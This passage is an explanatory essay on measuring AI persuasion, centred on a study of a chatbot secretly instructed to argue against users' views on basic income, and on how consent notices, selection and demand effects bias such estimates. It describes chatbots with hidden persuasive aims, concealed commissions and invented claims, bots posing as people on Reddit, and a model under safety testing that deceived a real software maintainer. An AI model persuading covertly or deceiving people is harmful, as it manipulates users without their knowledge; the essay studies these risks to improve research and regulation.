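Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, kept much of the realism while still asking for consent. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and e-mailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. The consent form gave the study's length and pay, and stated that participants might be exposed to persuasive information.

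Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks, without persuasion about the study's main topic, to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). This is stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot hides its aim from a person who may or may not know that a study is under way. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. All participants could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations on any topic.

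Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and to add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it was not to raise the subject. At the end of the eight weeks, all participants answered three questions about basic income. One of the groups whose chatbot had no hidden instruction then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All participants then answered the questions again.

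Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% interval that just touches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues convert these effects into votes by counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes in a referendum. The open conversation would have shifted 21 voters in a hundred. The stealth chatbot would have shifted about one, which is too few to distinguish from no effect.

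### Why hiding the aim is not the explanation

The two groups differed in much more than whether the aim was hidden, so the comparison does not show that persuasion works about ten times better when it is open.

| | Stealth chatbot | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who met the argument | About half | Nearly all |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
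| Place in the conversation | A remark about something related | The whole subject |
| Time between argument and questions | Hours to weeks | None |
| Aim | Hidden | Obvious |

Many people in the stealth group never received the treatment. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of their conversations. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to a third of them, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject.

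Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those the argument did reach. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction did nothing to people who never heard the argument, the whole average effect must come from those who did:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

Before rounding, the figure is 0.068 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.136. The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective overall, but reaching more people accounts for only a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five reflects the difference between hearing a few remarks and having a full conversation about the subject.

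People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had 2.4 times as many conversations containing persuasive remarks as people with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. A sentence or two about basic income in reply to a question about rent is a weak argument, even when repeated often.

Timing probably mattered too. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. These people were not a random selection, so some other difference could explain the larger effect. But AI persuasion faded over months in the June 2026 study of elite debaters, and some of the stealth chatbot's effect from August may also have faded by the end of September.

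The best evidence about concealment is in the appendix. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, they instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to disclose this aim. The others got a balanced discussion. The slanted chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic income instruction, although its aim was just as hidden. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable. The two effects are not exactly comparable, because the topic was different and the slanted chatbot was compared with a balanced discussion. Still, a hidden aim clearly did not prevent persuasion once people were talking about the subject.

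In Salvi and colleagues' study, the subtle bookseller did worse than the blatant one, but it also made a different sales pitch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concealment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study is a better test. Their disclosure card halved the chatbot's effect while the chatbot's instructions stayed the same.

Velez and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion that their data support better. A company that secretly told its chatbot to promote a policy would have few chances to do so, because people seldom bring up any given political subject. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations on their platform. This protection wouldn't extend to the savings bond, because the woman with £5,000 raises the subject herself, asks for a recommendation and may keep asking questions until she has decided.

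### What participants noticed, and what they had been told

Participants in the stealth group showed some awareness of the persuasion. Compared with people whose chatbot had no hidden instruction, they rated theirs 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on feeling biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The two groups did not detectably differ in their trust in the chatbot or the number of messages they sent. The open chatbot was far more conspicuous. Participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the one that chatted about autumn.

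The small rise in suspicion is hard to interpret because the consent form said participants might encounter persuasive information, which might have led them to look for it. The weekly surveys also asked about basic income, which could have helped an attentive participant guess the subject. People using a commercial chatbot would have neither clue.

Velez and colleagues raise this themselves. Among the features that may have led them to understate what a determined company could achieve, they list that participants "knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information". They cite the warning experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by DiGiuseppe and Robison. Everyone had the same notice, so the study can't measure its influence, but the notice is unlikely to explain the small result. People had read it weeks before the stealth persuasion began, whereas in some of the older experiments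 a delay of a few minutes was enough to wipe out the effect of a warning. And if it had worked as well as Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which removed 46% of the effect, the unwarned effect would still be only

$$\frac{0.034}{1 - 0.46} \approx 0.063$$

standard deviations. The other limits that they mention cut both ways. Basic income is a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and the payments and suggested topics created openings that ordinary use would not. But the chatbot was deliberately gentle, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources.

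### Covert and consented designs compared

| | Reddit experiment | Velez and colleagues | One conversation with a consent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Unpaid people with no warning, on a forum for arguments | Paid everyday use of a new chatbot, with a general notice | A set topic with an unfamiliar partner, soon after the notice |
| Control | No posts without an AI reply; success defined by the forum | Random assignment, full transcripts, repeated surveys | Random assignment, and everyone hears the argument |
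| Correction of harm | Reaches only people who see an announcement | Possible for every participant | Possible before the participant leaves |
| Repeatability | Against the platform's rules | Possible, but slow and expensive | Quick and fairly cheap |

A study's realism depends on more than the lack of a notice. When Velez and colleagues let people choose their own subjects, persuasion was a tenth as strong as in conversations on an assigned subject. The warnings that worked in the 2026 opinion experiments reduced the persuasive effect by between a quarter and a half. These figures come from different studies and topics, but for political persuasion they suggest that assigning a subject can distort an estimate more than warning people does. A covert study that assigned the subject would still have the larger distortion. For purchases and financial advice, where people come to the chatbot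 with a subject in mind, the notice may distort the estimate more.

Covert studies can be well controlled. A company could secretly change its chatbot for a random half of its customers and record everything they did afterwards, which would combine the Reddit study's unsuspecting subjects with the precision of a laboratory. The Reddit researchers had less control partly because they worked on somebody else's platform, among people they had not recruited. Tests that are not meant to study people can also involve people who were not recruited. In July 2026, a model that the AI Security Institute was testing deceived the maintainer of a real software project, who had not consented to take part in any study.

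The clearest advantage of consented studies is that they make harm easier to correct. The interviewee in Horizons says that researchers who go without consent still owe people a prompt debriefing and a chance to withdraw their data. This is hardly feasible on a public forum. The researchers could have messaged the people who posted, but not those who only read the comments. Someone who came across the invented trauma counsellor in January and never returned to the forum may still believe the advice. Costello and colleagues could rebut the false claims about conspiracy theories one by one because they knew who had heard which claim. Velez and colleagues likewise had transcripts and a way to contact each participant, and they set up alerts so that staff could step in if a conversation turned dangerous.

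Other researchers can try to replicate the 2026 result because Velez and colleagues published the hidden instruction word for word, along with their analysis plan and six departures from it. One departure was to cancel a follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The Reddit result is much harder to check. The researchers have withdrawn the draft and given up the data, and Reddit has tightened its detection of fake accounts. A new team would also be studying users who have now read that some of the people who persuaded them were invented by bots.

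## What a study with warned participants measures

The same study can be valid for one question and misleading for another. Suppose participants have read that some partners may deceive them, and a chatbot then raises their rating of a savings bond by six points. A regulator may want to know how much the chatbot would change the rating of a woman with £5,000 who is at home and has read no such notice. Six points is probably the wrong figure for this unwarned effect.

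A consumer group might instead ask how much the chatbot sways people who already know that AI can mislead them. For that question, the six points may need no correction. But participants read a notice about the study minutes before the conversation, while someone at home may only remember a news story from last year about dishonest chatbots. This question will matter more if the public becomes warier. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers may gradually get better at noticing AI persuasion as they learn that it happens, which would also make hidden persuasion less effective.

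A company choosing between two models may only want to know which one manipulates more. The size of the effect then matters less than whether the notice changes which model ranks higher.

### Correcting for the warning

The regulator has to work back from the warned effect to the unwarned one. The definition of the warning reduction, *r*, gives

$$\text{warned effect} = (1 - r) \times \text{unwarned effect}$$

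so dividing the measured effect by 1 − *r* recovers the unwarned effect. In the political experiments by Orchinik and Rand, *r* was 48.1%. If the notice in the savings study worked equally well, the unwarned effect would be

$$\frac{6}{1 - 0.481} \approx 11.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for their estimate of *r* runs from 36.8% to 59.5%, which gives anything from 9.5 to 14.8 points.

That range treats the measured effect of six points as exact. If it has a standard error of one point, the study's own interval is about four to eight points, and combining both sources of error gives an unwarned effect of roughly 8 to 17 points. The correction is less reliable when the warning works better. If *r* is 90%, a measured effect of one point implies an unwarned effect of ten, and if *r* is 95%, it implies twenty. Few studies could measure such a small remaining effect precisely enough to scale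 it up.

The formula also assumes that a warning removes a fixed share of the effect. If a warning instead removed a fixed number of points, the regulator should add that number to the measured effect rather than divide. Orchinik and Rand estimated a reduction of 2.06 points, which would raise the measured 6 points to 8.1. The two corrections differ by 3.5 points, even though they use the same experiments.

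### The same correction in a bookshop

The value of *r* from one study can be badly wrong for another. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book without persuasion. Persuasion raised that share by 34.4 percentage points, or by 28.7 points when shoppers had received a warning, so *r*, the proportion of the effect that the warning removed, was only about 17%.

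Suppose the researchers had tested only the warned shoppers and borrowed the 48% from politics. They would have estimated the unwarned effect as

$$\frac{28.7}{1 - 0.48} \approx 55 \text{ percentage points}$$

when it was really 34. They would have predicted that 82% of unwarned shoppers would choose a sponsored book, but only 61% did. Leaving the result uncorrected would have put them about 6 points too low, while the correction would have put them 21 points too high.

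*r* may carry over better from one political question to another. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across housing policy and 15 other political questions, but many of their estimates for single questions were imprecise, so they could have missed sizeable differences. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning removed only 28% of a chatbot's effect on economic beliefs. Borrowing a value of *r* therefore requires a study with a similar warning, topic and outcome, and no such study exists for a lying chatbot and a consent notice.

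### The claim that the result is a lower bound

Researchers who don't trust the correction can make a more modest claim. Warned participants were on guard, so the chatbot would move everybody else at least as far. A measured effect of six points would then mean "six or more", which might be enough to show that a model is dangerous. The claim has four premises:

1. A warning never increases the effect.
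2. People who agree to take part are no easier to influence than other people.
3. The study does not expose people to more persuasion than they would meet in ordinary life.
4. Participants do not answer to please the researcher.

Most of the evidence supports the premise that warnings reduce influence. In the 2026 experiments, warnings about a chatbot's motives or bias reduced its average effect, although the reduction among shoppers could have been due to chance. The exceptions come from older studies. A definite notice of deception roughly doubled conformity in Finney's line-judgement experiment, and in some of the studies Wood and Quinn reviewed, warned participants moved towards a position before hearing any argument for it.

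A notice can also make the chatbot more effective if the researchers tell it in its instructions that participants have consented. An operator who wanted to deceive the public could make the same claim falsely, as the Reddit researchers did, but a study that includes this claim doesn't show what the model would do without it.

The premise is even weaker for the effect of a lie. Suppose again that without a notice the honest chatbot raises ratings by 8 points and the lying one by 14. The notice makes people doubt both chatbots, but the lying one's invented state guarantee reassures some of them. The honest chatbot's effect might then fall to 4 points and the lying one's only to 12. Both chatbots have become less persuasive, but the measured effect of the lie, which is the difference between them, has risen from 6 points to 8.

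### Who agrees to take part

A notice may change who takes part as well as how participants behave. People who distrust researchers or AI are presumably the most likely to leave after reading about deception. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. If these people leave, the remaining sample is easier to influence than the original group.

The size of this bias depends on how many distrustful people refuse to take part. Suppose a chatbot moves 70% of people by 12 points and the other 30%, who are distrustful, by 4, for an average of 9.6. If half of the distrustful people refuse, the average among participants rises to 10.6. If all of them refuse, it rises to 12, which overstates the effect on the public by a quarter.

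The stroke study that Miller and colleagues cited offers limited reassurance about refusals. In *Patients' evaluation of informed consent to postponed information*, Boter, van Delden and colleagues (2004) told patients leaving hospital that the study had an additional research question, which involved no risk but which the researchers couldn't reveal until later because knowing it would affect the results. Five of the 123 eligible patients declined. Four gave their age as the reason, and the fifth had found filling in questionnaires a burden in the past.

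With so few refusals, selection can't distort an average much. Even if the study would have had no effect on the five who declined, the average effect for all 123 would be only 4% smaller than for the 118 who joined. But Boter and colleagues had no comparison group with an ordinary consent form, and their notice did not mention deception. Their patients were also dealing with a hospital that had just treated them, and it is easier to turn down a stranger who offers a few dollars to talk to a deceptive chatbot.

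After six months, Boter and colleagues sent the patients a letter explaining what they had withheld. Of the 79 who said they had read it, none trusted doctors less and one was less willing to join another study. This matters because people who feel cheated after a debriefing may not join another study, which would leave later samples with even fewer suspicious participants.

Velez and colleagues, by contrast, enrolled fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they invited to their eight-week study of stealth persuasion. This low rate is weak evidence of the notice's effect, because only 7,099 people opened the first survey, which contained the consent form, so nearly everyone who did not enrol had never read it. Of the 2,676 who started but did not enrol, some refused consent and others stopped. The mention of persuasive information may have put some of them off.

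Still, when so few people join, the worst-case calculation that worked for the stroke patients is useless, and researchers have to argue that the volunteers resemble everyone else. Velez and colleagues could check this against voter records. Registered Democrats made up 43% of the people they invited and 52% of those they randomized, while the share of Republicans fell from 26% to 16%. The share who had voted in 2024 rose from 73% to 83%. Researchers can correct for these differences by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but they can't use voter records to correct for differences in how trusting or easily persuaded people are, because the records don't include those traits.

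Where participants are recruited may also affect the results. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues had 1,000 people on Prolific talk either to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income or to one that discussed something else. Depending on the model, the argument moved opinion by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation in the main study. The voters in the main study had already answered questions about basic income every week, which may have made their opinions firmer, so this is not a clean comparison of the two populations. Still, the result does not support the assumption that people who sign up for paid studies are typical.

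Participants can also drop out after reading a warning. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of unwarned participants dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% of those who read the general warning and 11.6% of those who read the specific one. These differences could be due to chance. But if the most resistant people dropped out, the warned group would look more persuadable than it was, and the estimate of *r* would be too low.

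### More persuasion than people would meet

The evidence against the premise about exposure is strong, at least for politics. A participant who has agreed to talk about a subject for ten minutes hears the whole argument. In the eight-week study, where people chose their own subjects, the stealth chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the assigned conversation. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

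The average effect on a population is the effect on people who have the conversation multiplied by the share who have it:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share exposed} \times \text{effect on those exposed}$$

If one saver in twenty asks the chatbot about bonds, a six-point effect on those who ask averages 0.3 points across all savers. So six points can't be a lower bound for savers in general. It might be a lower bound for people who ask, such as the woman with £5,000, especially if they return to the chatbot several times before deciding.

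### Answering to please the researcher

Participants sometimes guess what a researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. In a persuasion study, someone might raise their rating of the bond because the experiment seems to be about getting them to do so.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) tested how strong this tendency can be in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With a stronger hint, that participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, the gap averaged 0.6 standard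 deviations.

If ratings of the bond have a standard deviation of 25 points, these gaps are about 3 and 15 points. In a study that measured an effect of six points, the smaller gap could account for about half of the result and the larger for all of it.

Other tests have found little sign of demand effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that revealing the researchers' intent did not change the results. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that people on Prolific who learned a study's hypothesis believed it but did not change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that demand effects have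 limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), discusses a less reassuring explanation, that participants in online surveys may not have read the hint carefully enough to act on it. Participants in a chatbot study have less chance to miss the point, because the chatbot argues for the bond throughout the conversation and the researcher then asks about the bond again.

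A notice about deception also leaves it unclear what would please the researcher. Some participants may think the researcher wants the chatbot to succeed, while others may treat the study as a test of whether they can spot a liar. Those who want to pass the test will resist the chatbot, which makes the measured effect too small, but it is still a valid lower bound.

Measuring what people do is a partial check on polite questionnaire answers, because an action usually takes more effort than moving a slider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that asked people after a conversation whether they wished to sign a petition, and found sizeable effects on signing. These results make it harder to dismiss AI persuasion as mere politeness, but signing takes only a few seconds, and a participant might also do it to be helpful.

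Small failures of several premises can add up. Suppose that the chatbot would move unwarned people by 8 points, and that the notice reduces this by a quarter, to 6. If the people who agree to take part are a tenth easier to influence than others, the study would measure 6.6. If participants' wish to please adds 2 points, it would measure 8.6. The researchers would then report that the true effect is at least 8.6 points, when it is 8.

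### Ranking two models

A company can compare two models without knowing how strongly each affects unwarned people, provided that warning participants reduces both effects by the same proportion. Suppose one model openly argues for buying a bond and would move unwarned people by 12 points. The other poses as an impartial adviser, hides its commission, and would move them by 14.

| Model | Unwarned effect | Warned effect if *r* is 40% for both | Warned effect if *r* is 30% for the open model and 50% for the concealing one |
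|---|---|---|---|
| Argues openly | 12.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Conceals its commission | 14.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |

If *r* is the same for both models, the concealing model still scores as more manipulative. But a notice about deception prompts people to look for hidden motives, which may make *r* higher for the concealing model. If *r* is 30% for the open model, the order reverses once *r* for the concealing model exceeds 40%. At 50%, for example, the company would release the more manipulative model in the belief that it was safer.

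The error could also go the other way. Participants who have read a notice may look for crude signs of deception, and so catch the clumsier model but miss a subtle one. In the bookshop, shoppers were about half as good at identifying the promoted books when the chatbot had instructions to be subtle. Nobody tested that chatbot on people who had received the warning, so it is unknown whether the warning would have weakened its influence less.

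Even when a notice doesn't change how the models rank, it makes the ranking harder to detect. In the example with equal values of *r*, the gap between the models shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many people. Many studies are already too small to rank models. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, but each model had only about 80 participants per condition. With groups of that size, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 22 percentage points or more.

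Researchers can check whether a warning reverses the ranking of two models, while still warning every participant, by testing both models with a mild notice and with a stronger one. If the stronger notice reduces the concealing model's effect more than the other model's, the ranking is unreliable. If the order holds and both effects fall by the same share, that is some evidence that the order would also hold with no notice, though going from no notice to a mild one could change the results more than going from mild to strong.

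### Designs that would measure the bias

The most direct way to measure a notice's effect is to assign it at random, as Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005 for patients recovering from surgery. They thought it might be worth repeating the experiment in different kinds of study and with different patient groups. The difference between politics and shopping is a good reason to do so.

For a chatbot study, researchers would need three groups: one that reads the notice and talks to the persuading chatbot, one that talks to the same chatbot without the notice, and a control group that talks about something else. Suppose each group has 600 people, ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and first ratings explain 45% of the variation in final ones. If the true effects are 9 points with the notice and 12 without, *r* is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 41%. If a later study finds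 an effect of six points, correcting it with that range gives an effect between 6.6 and 10.2 points. This range is much narrower than the guess borrowed from politics, and it is based on a notice that mentions deception.

This design assumes that the notice changes participants' behaviour without changing who takes part. If more people refuse after reading it, the two chatbot groups are no longer comparable, so researchers should at least count how many leave each version of the form. Recruiting only people who have already accepted deception in general, as Prolific allows, would reduce the difference in refusals, but the group without the notice would then be partly warned. An ethics board may let researchers omit the notice when the risk is minimal, which limits the test to mild lies. A value of *r* measured with a false interest rate may not apply to a false state guarantee.

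If a board won't allow an unwarned group, researchers can vary the share of partners they tell participants are deceptive, then extrapolate to 0%. Suppose a chatbot's effect is 9 points when participants are told that 10% of partners are deceptive, 8 points when they are told 30%, and 7 points when they are told 50%. A straight line through these results gives an effect of 9.5 points at 0%.

This method assumes that mentioning deception has no effect beyond that of the stated share of deceivers, but truth-default theory suggests that it does. If the mention alone reduced the chatbot's effect by 3 points, the real unwarned effect would be 12.5 and the line would underestimate it. A curved relationship can cause the opposite error. In the signal detection example, a line through the results for 10% and 50% would put the lying chatbot's unwarned effect at 15.7 points, although it was 14.

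Researchers can also wait weeks between the consent form and the persuasion, so that participants have stopped thinking about the notice. Velez and colleagues did this with all their participants. To measure the effect of the delay, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to talk to the persuading chatbot on the day they sign and the other half to talk to it a month later. If the later group's views change more, the difference is an estimate of how much a fresh notice reduces persuasion.

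The estimate depends on people forgetting the notice and on nothing else changing in the meantime. Some participants will not come back after a month, and those who do may be keener or more trusting than those who drop out. Regular surveys can remind people that they are in a study. Waiting also raises an ethical problem, because it works best when participants no longer remember that someone may lie to them. They authorized the deception, but those who have forgotten this may also have forgotten that they can leave.

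Asking about suspicion is much easier, and most studies could do it. After the last rating, researchers ask participants whether anything seemed false or biased and, if so, what. When Salvi and colleagues asked such questions, only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot covertly promoted the sponsored books reported noticing any bias. Those who did were mostly right about which books it favoured. Agreeing in general to deceptive studies on Prolific had evidently not made most participants alert to the chatbot's promotion.

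The answers are less useful for correcting the estimated effect. Dropping everyone who reports suspicion and treating the rest as unwarned can inflate the estimate. Suppose a chatbot moves 70% of people by ten points and leaves 30% unmoved, and the unmoved people say afterwards that they had suspected it all along. The average effect is seven points, but dropping these participants raises it to ten, even if the notice made nobody suspicious. Comparing the share of suspicious people in groups with and without a notice avoids this problem because it keeps everyone in the analysis. The comparison measures how much suspicion the notice caused, but not how much the notice changed the effect, since people often follow advice from a chatbot they distrust.

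For the wish to please, de Quidt and colleagues developed a method that deliberately exaggerates it. Researchers tell random halves of the chatbot group and of the control group that they expect higher or lower ratings than normal. Suppose the chatbot group averages 63 with the upward hint and 59 with the downward one, and the control group averages 53 and 50. The smallest effect consistent with these results pairs the chatbot group's low figure with the control group's high one, and the largest does the reverse:

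$$59 - 53 = 6 \quad\text{to}\quad 63 - 50 = 13 \text{ points}$$

If the lower figure is well above zero, a wish to please can't explain the whole effect. De Quidt and colleagues applied their weaker hints to a test of whether pay makes people work harder and got a narrow range, around 11% of the effect.

The method assumes that hints move people in the intended direction on average, which seems safe. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth compared the same people's choices with and without an upward hint, and report in their *Online Appendix* that 7 of 266 people moved in the opposite direction in a sharing game, as did 16 of 247 in an investment game. The method also assumes that the open hint is stronger than any hint participants have already picked up from the study. This is less certain when a chatbot has just spent ten minutes pushing them toward one answer.

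Part of what looks like a demand effect may also belong in the measurement. De Quidt and colleagues note that when an experimenter stands in for an authority such as an employer, the wish to please may be part of the real-world response. A risk assessment should count a saver who buys the bond because she doesn't want to disappoint a friendly chatbot, since the chatbot has influenced her, but not one who raises her rating to help the researcher.

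De Quidt and colleagues point out that their bounds fail if participants are so used to second-guessing experimenters that they ignore the hint. People who have just agreed to be deceived may ignore it too, because they have good reason to wonder whether "we expect higher ratings" is one of the deceptions. Researchers could find the bounds in a separate study with honest chatbots and no notice, but they would then have to assume that warning people about lies doesn't change how eager they are to please the researcher.
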